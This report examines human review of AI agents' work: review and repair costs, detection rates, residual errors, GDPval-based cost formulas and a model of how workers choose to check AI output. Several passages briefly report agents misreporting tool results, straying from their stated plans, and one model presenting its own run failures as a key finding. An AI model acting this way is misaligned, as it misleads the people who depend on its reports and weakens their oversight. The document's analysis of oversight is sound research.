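# Human editing and oversight of AI agents, and the cost of the errors that remain

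## What an agent hands over, and what can still be wrong with it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, web browsers and other software. Most agents in 2026 run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Where a basic chatbot returns one answer to a request, an agent may open a folder, read the files in it, write a small program to process them, look at the result and change its approach, all without being told which steps to take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts this flexibility among the core benefits of agents. It also means that testing before release cannot cover everything, because nobody can list every sequence of steps an agent might take.

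An agent's output is what it hands over for use, such as a draft letter, a spreadsheet or a change to a program's code. An action is a step that changes something outside the draft, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. A person can take time to correct an output because nothing has happened yet, but an action has already happened by the time anyone looks at the result, and some actions cannot be reversed. Mitchell and colleagues warn of agents that silently edit or delete files, make private data public or carry out unauthorized financial transactions. The boundary between outputs and actions is not always obvious. For example, saving a new version of a file over the only copy looks like writing, but it also deletes the old version.

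### One wrong figure

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers each month. The agent reads the invoices and correspondence and fills in a payment sheet of 80 rows, each with a supplier, a bank account and an amount. The sheet is an output. Once an accountant has approved it, the agent logs in to the company's bank and sends 80 payments, which are actions.

One of the suppliers invoiced 7,450 euros and later sent a credit note for 1,200 euros because part of the delivery was faulty. The company owes 6,250 euros, but the agent overlooks the credit note and enters 7,450. The row looks normal because the amount appears on a real invoice from the right supplier. The consultant John D. Cook explains in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* why language models tend to make this kind of error. A language model predicts the words likely to come next, so its output is plausible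 even when it is wrong. A model asked for the capital of Illinois might answer Chicago, but it would not answer Seattle.

The accountant now compares each row with the supplier's documents, which takes two minutes a row, or 160 minutes in total. This is the review cost, the time or money spent checking the agent's work whether or not it contains an error. If the accountant finds the credit note, they change one cell and the total updates automatically. The minute this takes is the repair cost, the time or money spent correcting an error once somebody has found it. It is low because the correction is a local edit, one that changes part of the output and leaves the correct parts as they were. If the accountant could only tell the agent to produce the sheet again, they would have 80 new rows to check, and some that had been right might now be wrong.

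If the accountant misses the credit note, the office pays 7,450 euros and depends on the supplier to return 1,200 of it. Suppose the sheet contained five errors and the accountant noticed four. The detection rate, the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer notices, is then 80%. The fifth is a residual error, one that remains after the person has reviewed and edited the work. An error that the accountant found but corrected wrongly would also be residual. Better editing tools make the four noticed errors easier to fix, but they don't help with the fifth. The accountant also can't work out the detection rate from the finished sheet, because nobody in the office knows that there were originally five errors.

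Even if the sheet is correct, the agent can still mishandle the payment. Mitchell and colleagues describe "tool hallucination", in which an agent invokes a tool that does not exist, calls a real one with the wrong parameters or misreports what the tool returned. The agent could send a different sum from the approved 6,250 or record a failed payment as complete, and reviewing the sheet would not catch either error.

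### Where a person can step in

A human in the loop is a person who can review, change or stop an agent's work before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's feedback helps train the system. The user of an agent now has all three jobs, in addition to the work the agent was supposed to help with.

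The accountant could have dealt with the wrong figure before, during or after the work. These three points correspond closely to three properties that *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, defines for agents that write software.

The person can examine the plan before the agent starts work. This is a check on task alignment, which Wang and colleagues measure as sim(z_H, z_C), the similarity between the task as the human meant it (z_H) and the task as the agent inferred it from the instruction (z_C). In the example, the plan might read "take the amount from each invoice". An accountant who adds "less any credit note" prevents the errors that would come from ignoring credit notes. However, an agent need not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent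 will do. The researchers regard this as one of the shortcuts that weaken oversight.

While the agent works, the person can redirect individual steps. Wang and colleagues call an agent steerable if it recognizes when the task could go more than one way, asks the user to choose, and acts on the answer. They measure steerability by comparing what the agent did after a user intervened at such a moment with what it should have done. For the payment sheet, a steerable agent that found an invoice and a credit note from the same supplier would stop and ask which amount is due. Permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a single action before the agent performs it, also belong to this stage. People who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue.

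After the work, the person checks the result. Wang and colleagues define verifiability as the expected agreement between the user's verdict on the output and the correct verdict. This measure is broader than the detection rate because it also falls when an accountant "corrects" a row that was right. They also found evidence that agents make checking harder than necessary. Among successful repairs in SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repair tasks, the agents' changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions, so a reviewer had more to read for the same result.

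The third point comes too late for an action. Anyone who checks the bank statement will see the overpayment, but by then the money has gone. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must assess an agent's operations while it is running, because some actions are irreversible and a review of outputs does not detect some errors.

### The cost of an error and the cost of checking

To decide how much of this a task needs, Cook draws a graph with the seriousness of an error on the horizontal axis and the difficulty of checking on the vertical one. Image generation sits at the bottom left, because a bad picture usually does little harm and a glance is enough to judge it. Code can fall anywhere on the graph. An experienced programmer who could have written the code unaided will find its faults fairly easily, but someone who cannot program should not generate code for a safety-critical system.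 Tasks in the top right, where errors are serious and checking is difficult, should be avoided unless the errors can be made less harmful or the checking easier.

The payment sheet's position on this graph can change. While the sheet is a draft, the wrong figure takes a minute to correct. Once the agent sends the payments, the same figure costs 1,200 euros and leads to some awkward correspondence, so the task moves to the right although the agent's accuracy has not changed. The company could move it back to the left by holding payments for a day before release, or move it down by having the agent attach the source documents to each row.

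The graph does not show how often errors occur or whether anybody checks for them. Cook gives an example of a failure to check, an audiobook with AI narration whose producer had not fixed the pronunciation errors, though finding them required only listening.

### Left alone, or corrected cheaply

People who study agents disagree about what would make them useful. One view is that an agent becomes useful when it is reliable enough to be left alone. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, that he expects people and AI together to outperform either working alone, but thinks that, as in chess, it will "eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone". Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) make a similar argument from AI's current abilities in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They write that output below the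 standard can help, but a person still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake. They expect a much larger economic impact as AI meets the standard on more tasks and people hand those tasks over.

The case for letting agents run alone is stronger if people are poor reviewers, and there is a good deal of evidence that they are. Mitchell and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents work faster than people can review, and warns that this can set in unnoticed, long before any particular failure. But poor reviewing does not by itself show that agents should run alone. Mitchell and colleagues instead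 conclude that developers and employers should give the reviewer's needs the same weight as the agent's capability.

Wang and colleagues argue the opposite, that an agent's value lies in how well people can steer and correct it. Their main reason is that instructions are never complete. Users leave constraints unstated, the agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains further, and new misunderstandings follow. They also deny that human involvement is a temporary workaround for immature models. In their account, people and agents often discover what the work should be while doing it, and agents that perform better alone would not replace that process. The chess comparison then seems weaker, because the rules of chess define winning, whereas nobody had told the payment agent how the company treats credit notes.

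Experience with recent models gives this some support. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgment of one model, and some of the users he quotes disagree, but it suggests that a model can be good at solving problems without being good at understanding what users want.

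The other reason for preferring correction is that some errors will always remain. Cook argues that the possible prompts far outnumber a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned), so no model can answer every prompt with complete accuracy. If so, some prompt will produce an error, but errors on a routine job such as the payment sheet could still be either frequent or extremely rare. Resolving the disagreement therefore depends on how often the agent errs, how many of its errors a reviewer notices, and how fully anyone can state the task in advance, all of which differ from task to task.

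### Agents on real work in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI gave agents its own staff's tasks to test how close they are to working unaided. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, which Epoch published in October. Six models attempted each of 11 tasks once, without human help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and designing research projects. Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee would get. Epoch scored the results on the criteria it would use to judge an employee, and a score of 100% meant that it would be fine to automate the task.

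The top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points. Hong, Burnham and Bye call that a failed task, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. They add that a 65% score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have earned the easier points.

The second round followed on November 17. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

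The recurring faults in the October round were mostly errors of judgment. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it was asked for a graphic, but it put too much information in the chart for it to communicate well. In an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of responses so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, so an editor who checked only the number would have missed the error in interpretation.

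Ethan Mollick similarly observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weak points of the newest models are no longer simple errors or inventions and have become harder to describe. But models still get figures wrong. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's result on a test that requires a model to take the right numbers from real spreadsheets and reports, much as the payment agent must. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so its accuracy on a single run would be higher than 62.5%, but a company could not tell from one run which answers were unstable.

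Agents working without supervision score lower on a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, though scores are rising. The index consists of real freelance projects, and an agent succeeds on a project only if human judges rate its work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's tests.

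All these tests measure agents working alone. None records how long a person would need to bring a deficient output up to standard, which advocates of correction would want to know. Staff at Epoch AI have reported cases that point in opposite directions. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho describes having an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, write an article from data in early 2026. The draft looked acceptable, but so much was slightly off, in style and in fact, that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch, because repairing it would have taken more work. Epoch has, however, dropped basic chart-making from its test and now partly automates it, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try "most of the time". That is probably enough because a badly drawn chart is easy to spot and quick to replace, though a neat chart drawn from the wrong data would be neither.

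## Estimating what the agent's work costs, including errors that slip through

Epoch AI scored the agents' drafts in its tests but left out the costs of reviewing them, fixing or redoing the poor ones, and failing to catch errors. In 2025 a team at OpenAI estimated most of these costs for office work, using a calculation simple enough for a company to repeat with its own figures.

### Check the draft and redo it if it fails

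For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn work from their own jobs into tasks for AI models. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file, often based on reference documents. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked the model's work against a professional's, with neither labeled.

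To estimate the saving, the researchers imagined an expert who asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert needs to review a draft, and H is the time the expert would need to do the task unaided. The expert accepts a share w of the drafts and rejects the remaining 1 − w. The expert spends R on every draft and a further H on each one they reject.

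H averaged 404 minutes, which the task writers reported and other experts validated. R was 109 minutes, according to software that recorded how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, drafted about 90 times as fast as an expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes. Its w was 39%. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the whole job only 1.12 times as fast (404 / 360) as when an expert does it alone.

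The same formula applies to money. At median wages, the expert's own work costs $361 per task and the review costs $86, while the model's draft costs less than a dollar. The expected cost with GPT-5 is about $307, a saving of $54 per task.

Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who rejects bad drafts and asks for new ones until one is acceptable. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, because an expert who accepts 39% of drafts needs on average 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, attempts. With GPT-5, the expected time is 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working without AI. The table gives their results for four models. A value below 1 means the expert would have finished sooner without AI.

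| Model | Drafts accepted (w) | Drafting alone | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o drafted the fastest of the four models but was the only one that made the job slower. A draft saves time only if w × H is larger than M + R, so w has to exceed (M + R) / H, which is about 28% with these figures. GPT-4o fell below that threshold. The same threshold applies to a second attempt, which takes as long as the first and has the same chance of success. Repeated attempts therefore save more time with the models above the threshold and lose more with GPT-4o.

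Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula is too hard on the models, because in practice an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing. But the published figure also uses one average w for all tasks, which biases it in the models' favor. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded 68% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The average would still be 39%, but the expected time with unlimited tries would be about 650 minutes, because the expert would spend days rejecting drafts of the hard tasks. An expert who gives up after one or two failures avoids most of this reviewing.

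### Repairing part of the draft

The formula treats a failed draft as worthless, since the expert who rejects it spends as long on the task as if the draft had never existed. But a spreadsheet with one wrong cell doesn't need 404 minutes of work. A repair fraction, k, accounts for this. It is the repair cost as a share of the cost of doing the whole task by hand:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × k × H

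When k is 1, this is the original formula. The figures below are a worked example based on GDPval's averages, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not calculate them.

If k is 0.25, meaning that a repair takes a quarter as long as a fresh start, the repair term for GPT-5 falls from 246 minutes to 0.61 × 0.25 × 404, or about 62. The expected time is then 175 minutes, and the gain rises from 1.12 to about 2.3 times. If unacceptable drafts had to be fully redone, reaching the same gain would require 1 − w to fall to 0.61 × 0.25, or about 0.15, which means raising the share of acceptable drafts from 39% to about 85%. This calculation supports the view that an agent can be useful even when most of its drafts need repair.

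It is harder to say whether 0.25 is realistic, because GDPval measured how bad the failures were but not what it took to repair them. Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts to rate the model's work. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that using the work would do real harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. About 26% were bad and unfit for use, but not catastrophic. In 23% of cases, the new rater disagreed with the first and preferred the model's version. The remaining 48% or so were usable but weaker than the professional's work.

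If an expert had to redo the bad and catastrophic drafts from scratch and could send out the others as they were, k would average 0.29 and the gain would be 2.2 times. Polishing the weaker of the usable drafts would raise k. So 0.25 is only a little optimistic for GPT-5, at least for an employer who will accept work that is fit for use without being the best available. k varies widely between tasks. The accountant's missing credit note took one minute to fix, so k was close to zero. Anson Ho at Epoch AI found an AI-written article slower to repair than to rewrite, so k was above 1 and it made sense to discard the draft.

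Review time limits the gain from quicker repairs or a better model. Even with w at 100%, the expert still spends 109 minutes on the review, so the gain cannot exceed 404 / 113.5, or about 3.6 times. With k at 0.25, review takes 109 of the 175 minutes. Halving the review time would raise the gain from 2.3 to about 3.3, whereas raising w from 39% to 70% would raise it to only 2.8. A company in this position should focus on making outputs quicker to check, provided that the reviewer still finds as many errors.

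GDPval's 109 minutes is a rough guide to how long a review takes at work. The graders compared deliverables and wrote out their reasons. An employee approving a single draft would not do that, but might need to trace every figure to its source. The ratio of R to H matters more than either number, and a company can time both.

### What newer models change

GPT-5's 39% is out of date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The 70.9% includes ties with the professional as well as wins. The 39% in the original calculation probably does too, although Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of drafts that graders rated better than the human version. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

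The models of late 2026 have no comparable figure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which accompanied the release of the next generation in July, replaced the comparison with human experts by a score on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates models by their results against each other, using the Elo system from chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, on a scale that fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600. These ratings can't supply w, because they don't include a human professional.

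If we put GPT-5.5's 84.9% into the formula and count only the expert's own time, a task takes 109 + 0.151 × 404, or 170 minutes, a 2.4-fold speedup. With a repair fraction of 0.25, the task takes 124 minutes, 109 of them spent on review, and the speedup rises to about 3.3-fold. Quicker repair helps much less than it did with GPT-5 because there are fewer failures to repair.

Leaving out the model's time is reasonable if the expert can do something else while the model works, but that time is no longer negligible. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* describes that model as more than 11 times as fast as an expert, compared with 90 times for GPT-5, so a draft could take over half an hour.

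A company should be careful about using 85% as its own w. GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary context, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. The experts' standard also varies, as two graders agreed on which work was better only 71% of the time. In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, even models newer than GPT-5.5 did not reach the standard expected of an employee. Testing the agent on a few dozen tasks from the company's own files would give a more useful w than any published score.

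### The loss from errors nobody finds

So far the calculation has counted only the cost of work. It gives no reason to check properly. A reviewer who stares at each draft for 109 minutes and then approves it, whatever it contains, never has to redo anything. The gain would be 3.6 times, exactly as if the agent were perfect. To tell a careless reviewer from a reliable agent, the calculation needs a term for residual errors:

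expected loss = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate) × loss per error

The cost of errors that slip through depends on how often the agent errs, what share of its errors the reviewer misses, and how much a missed error costs. In the payment sheet, the agent made five errors in 80 rows, an error rate of 6.25%. The accountant spent two minutes checking each row and caught 80% of the errors. That leaves 80 × 0.0625 × 0.2 = 1 error a month. If that error is the overlooked credit note and the supplier never returns the money, the loss is 1,200 euros, or 15 euros per row.

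The repair fraction does not appear in this term, so cheaper editing does not reduce the loss. The number of steps does affect the loss, because errors build up over a long task and make the final output less accurate. The same term applies to the agent's actions, where it also affects how many a person should review.

GDPval's severity ratings allow an estimate of how large a loss would cancel the saving. This is another worked example, which uses GPT-5's figures and a repair fraction of 0.25, and assumes that the reviewers catch all the ordinary faults and half of the catastrophic ones.

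1. With AI, a task costs $0.76 for the draft, $86 for the review and 0.61 × 0.25 × $361 = $55 for repairs, about $142 in total. The expert alone costs $361, so the saving is $219.
2. GPT-5 fails on 61% of tasks and about 3% of those failures are catastrophic, which makes 0.61 × 0.03 = 1.83% of all tasks.
3. If reviewers miss half of them, a catastrophic error gets through in 0.915% of tasks, or about one in 110.
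4. The saving disappears when 0.00915 × L = $219, where L is the loss per missed case. This gives an L of about $24,000.

Together, 110 tasks save about $24,000, and one of them contains a catastrophic error that nobody noticed. That may be acceptable for a marketing brochure, but a wrong diagnosis or a fraudulent recommendation to a client can easily cost more than the amount saved.

The break-even loss depends heavily on the detection rate:

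| Catastrophic errors caught | Break-even loss, full redoing (k = 1) | Break-even loss, repair (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Half | $5,900 | $24,000 |
| 90% | $30,000 | $120,000 |

Cheap repair raises the break-even loss about fourfold by making each task more profitable, but the same number of catastrophic errors get through. Better detection reduces that number. If a missed case costs $24,000, catching 90% of cases instead of half is worth about $176 per task, twice the cost of the review. A second reviewer would then be well worth the cost if they found most of what the first one missed.

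Unaided experts also make serious mistakes, so none of this shows that working without AI is safer. Patwardhan and colleagues left out those mistakes and the cost of having a colleague or supervisor check the expert's work. The added risk from using AI is the difference between the two error rates. If experts working alone made a catastrophic error in 0.5% of tasks, the AI would add 0.415 percentage points, and the break-even loss would rise from $24,000 to about $53,000. If the experts' rate were above 0.915%, the reviewed AI work would be cheaper and safer.

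The $24,000 is only an illustration, because the 3% is a rounded figure for a model that is more than a year old, and nobody has measured how many such errors a reviewer would catch. Patwardhan and colleagues list the cost of catastrophic mistakes among the things their analysis does not capture. The method is more useful than the figure, because it requires a company to write down a detection rate and a loss before it claims a saving.

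### How much checking a worker will choose to do

A detection rate is partly a choice. People decide how carefully to check, and that decision depends on how tedious the work is and what they personally stand to lose. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of this decision. In their model a worker chooses d, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result. Both run from 0 to 1. The chance that the finished task is right is:

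success = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_w is the worker's own chance of getting the task right, and p_a is the AI's. There are three ways to succeed. The worker does the task and gets it right, the AI does it and gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and then redoes it correctly. The detection rate is φ(s), which depends on the effort s. The cost is:

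cost = (1 − d) × C_w + d × (C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w)

C_w and C_a are the costs of having the worker or the AI do the task, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. If the worker always delegates (d = 1) and always notices an error (φ = 1), the formula becomes C_a + C_v + (1 − p_a) × C_w. This is OpenAI's formula with different symbols, so the GDPval calculation is the special case in which the reviewer catches every error.

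From the success equation, the share of delegated tasks that end with a residual error, whether missed or wrongly corrected, is (1 − p_a) × (1 − φ(s) × p_w). This share does not include correct outputs that the worker spoils, because the model assumes the worker never rejects good work.

For the detection rate Huang and colleagues suggest a standard curve:

φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs)

α measures how good the worker is at finding errors. A worker who makes no effort finds none, and each additional unit of effort uncovers fewer errors than the one before. The reasoning is that a quick look catches the obvious errors, while the rest require slow work such as recalculating a result or consulting another expert. A worker with an α of 1 finds 39% of the errors at half of the maximum effort and 63% at full effort. With an α of 3, the figures are 78% and 95%.

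The worker then weighs the benefit of success and the loss from failure against the effort required. The employer makes a similar calculation, but usually has more at stake in the result and cares less about the worker's effort. However, the employer can't choose d and s, and sees only whether the task came out right.

From these assumptions Huang and colleagues prove that the worker will always settle on one of three ways of working:

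- manual work, in which the worker ignores the AI (d = 0)
- unchecked delegation, in which the worker hands the task over and accepts the result (d = 1, s = 0)
- checked delegation, in which the worker hands the task over and checks the result with some effort (d = 1, s above 0)

The worker delegates either everything or nothing because, for any given amount of checking, the net benefit rises or falls in a straight line with d. If delegating one more task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is better still. A worker who is slightly better off working by hand will therefore do every task by hand, then switch to delegating everything once the AI improves a little or a deadline makes manual work slightly less worthwhile. Huang and colleagues offer this sudden switch as an explanation for oversight failures that appear abruptly instead of building up.

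The sharpness of the jumps depends on the straight-line assumption. When the researchers added a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegated only part of their tasks and the change became smoother. Even without that cost, an organization with hundreds of different workers would probably shift gradually, because they would reach the threshold at different times.

### Why a better AI can lower quality

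One case from the paper's illustrative setting shows an awkward consequence of the jumps. The AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. Values and costs are in arbitrary units. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer counts 30% of the worker's effort as a cost of its own. The worker in this case is quick at the task, so doing it by hand costs 1.25, but is poor at finding errors in the AI's work (α = 0.1).

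Unchecked delegation would save this worker 1.25 in effort, but it would also lower the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss to the worker of 0.10 × 14 = 1.4. The worker therefore does the task by hand. The employer then buys a better AI that gets 70% right. Delegating now loses the worker only 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 and still saves 1.25, so the worker delegates everything. The worker doesn't check the output, because checking would find too few errors to justify the effort. The success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The employer loses 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 in results and gains back less than 0.4 through the saved effort.

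The employer has paid for a better tool and received worse work, although nobody was lazy, biased or mistaken about the AI. It made sense for the worker to rely on the tool, because it saved effort and most of the damage from its errors fell on someone else. When Huang and colleagues let workers overestimate the AI's accuracy, more of them delegated too much, and quality fell for a wider range of workers.

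Training can backfire in the same way if it stops too early. Suppose the AI is still at 65% and the same worker gradually gets better at finding errors. When α passes about 0.25, the worker switches from manual work to checked delegation, which has become slightly more attractive. At that point the worker finds only about 22% of the AI's errors, and the success rate drops from 75% to about 71%. The employer is better off than with an untrained worker only once α reaches nearly 0.4, which is a reason to finish the training before handing out the tool.

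Both cases depend on an AI that is less accurate than the person using it. Once the AI is at least as accurate, handing over the work unchecked can't lower the success rate, and recent models have probably reached this point on many well-specified tasks. Even then, the worker and the employer would disagree about checking. If the AI in the example got 95% right, errors would be so rare that a worker this quick would not check at all, even with the best error-finding ability in the example (α = 1), and the few remaining errors would go out unexamined. The employer, who loses more from each failure, would want anyone with an α above about 0.16 to check, and would gladly pay for it.

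Huang and colleagues consider paying workers for checking when the employer can observe it, for example through records of which sources a reviewer opened. In their example, even a small reward made more workers check and narrowed the range in which quality fell. They also found that training people to find errors was usually a cheaper way to bring a worker up to standard than training them to do the task faster. Both results come from chosen parameters rather than data from real workplaces, so they show that these effects can happen but not how often they do.

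### What cheap repair does and does not change

In the basic model, a worker who finds an error redoes the whole task. In an extension, Huang and colleagues multiply this correction cost by a fraction κ, which is the same as the repair fraction k. They find that redoing only part of the task lowers the cost of checked delegation but leaves the three regimes and the boundaries between them much the same.

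The repair fraction κ has no direct effect on how many tasks come out right, because it appears in the cost equation but not in the success equation, although a fraction of 0.25 doubled the gain in the GDPval example. Lowering κ also does nothing for workers who don't check, because they never find an error to repair. It could increase the number of correct tasks only by encouraging people to look for errors. For the quick worker above, finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 in better results, minus the cost of redoing the task. Reducing that cost from 1.25 to 0.31 raises the net value of finding an error from 9.25 to 10.19, or by about 10%. The increase is small because most of the value of finding an error comes from avoiding a failure.

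The effect is larger for slow workers. If doing the task by hand costs 5, the highest value in the example, the same repair fraction raises the net value of finding an error from 5.5 to 9.25. Good editing tools could therefore make some slow workers better checkers, but for everyone else they mainly save time on errors the worker would have found anyway.

### A detection rate from chest X-rays

Huang and colleagues used data from a study of chest X-rays to show how a hospital or company might fill in the equations. The data cover 324 patient cases and 33 clinicians, who read each of their cases both alone and with the AI's assessment, at least two weeks apart. The researchers calculated results for one clinician and 38 cases, counting a reading as a success only if it matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases and the AI in 36.8%.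 With the AI's assessment, the clinician succeeded in 39.5% and took about a third less time.

The detection rate can be calculated from the success equation. The AI failed in 63.2% of cases. If the clinician had noticed every failure and then had the usual 44.7% chance of getting the case right, the success rate would have risen by about 28 percentage points. It rose by 2.6 points, and dividing 2.6 by 28 gives a detection rate of 9.3%.

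This detection rate is strikingly low, but it rests on one extra success. The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 successes out of 38. Two more successes would have raised the detection rate to 28%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. The calculation also assumes that the clinician started from the AI's assessment and changed it only after noticing an error. A clinician who read the image independently and sometimes abandoned a correct answer because of the AI's assessment could have produced the same three percentages.

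Huang and colleagues say that the exercise maps data to the model but does not validate it. Their fitted model places this clinician in the manual-work regime, meaning the clinician would do better to ignore the AI. The example is useful to a company as a list of what to record: how often people succeed alone, how often the AI succeeds alone, how often they succeed together, and how long each takes. The company would need far more than 38 cases per person to estimate anyone's detection rate reliably.

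## Deciding which tasks need near-perfect accuracy

Most companies will have to decide which tasks to give an agent before they know how often any reviewer catches errors. They can still sort tasks by what an error would do and whether a person could realistically stop it. They can sort most tasks by asking the following five questions in order.

1. Can the company undo the effect? If it can, a person may correct errors afterwards. If it can't, any review has to come before the agent acts.
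2. How large is the worst loss? The average error is a poor guide, because one rare disaster can cost more than all the routine slips. If even the worst case is trivial, occasional spot checks are enough and the company can stop here.
3. Can a person tell right from wrong faster than they could do the work? If not, review costs more than it saves.
4. How many items reach each reviewer? The number of items times the minutes each one needs has to fit into the reviewer's day.
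5. Is there time to review at all? An agent that answers callers or reacts to an outage may have to act within seconds.

A task needs near-perfect accuracy if an error would be permanent and expensive, and if nobody could check the work properly because checking is slow, the volume is high or time is short. If a person can check the work, an agent with a noticeable error rate may be good enough, although any errors the reviewer misses will remain.

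*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. It argues that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a programmer approves the code before it takes effect. It says an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

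The accuracy that counts as "near-perfect" varies by task and can be calculated from the loss formula. Suppose a company tolerates an average loss of one euro per payment, and a wrong payment costs 1,200 euros. Without review, the agent can get at most one payment in 1,200 wrong, so it needs to be 99.92% accurate. If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the agent can get one in 240 wrong, so 99.58% is enough.

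### Five tasks

The table applies the questions to the two halves of the payment example and three other tasks. The answers are illustrations, and a company would have to fill in its own.

| Task | Can the company undo it? | Worst loss | Faster to check than to do? | Volume and time | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in the payment sheet | Yes, until approval | Small while it is a draft | Yes, at two minutes a row | 80 rows a month, no hurry | Moderate |
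| Sending the payments | Only if the recipient cooperates | A month's payments in the wrong accounts | Yes, but only before release | 80 at once, within seconds | Near-perfect |
| Drafting an email | Yes, until someone sends it | An awkward apology | Yes, at a glance | A few a day, no hurry | Modest |
| Advising a patient by message | No, once the patient acts on it | Serious injury or death | Often not | Dozens a day, some urgent | Near-perfect |
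| Changing a live database | Only with a recent backup | Loss of customer records | Only after a trial on a copy | One at a time, can usually wait | Near-perfect without a backup and a trial |

Sending the payments has the strictest accuracy requirement, but it also needs the least judgment. The approved sheet gives an account and an amount for every payment, so the company can send them with ordinary banking software and doesn't need a near-perfect agent.

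Restarting an agent after a crash is risky. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo its effects on the outside world, and that a restored agent may repeat payments it has already made. Conventional systems prevent this by giving a repeated request the same identifier as the original, so the recipient can discard the duplicate. But an agent writes the request again from scratch, and the new version may not match the original.

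The medical message fails on the third question because checking the agent's reply takes most of the work of writing it. If a patient asks whether to stop taking a drug before an operation, the reply can read well and still be wrong for that patient, so a clinician has to open the record and work out the right answer. The clinic could split the task, leaving replies about appointments to the agent and medical advice to the clinician.

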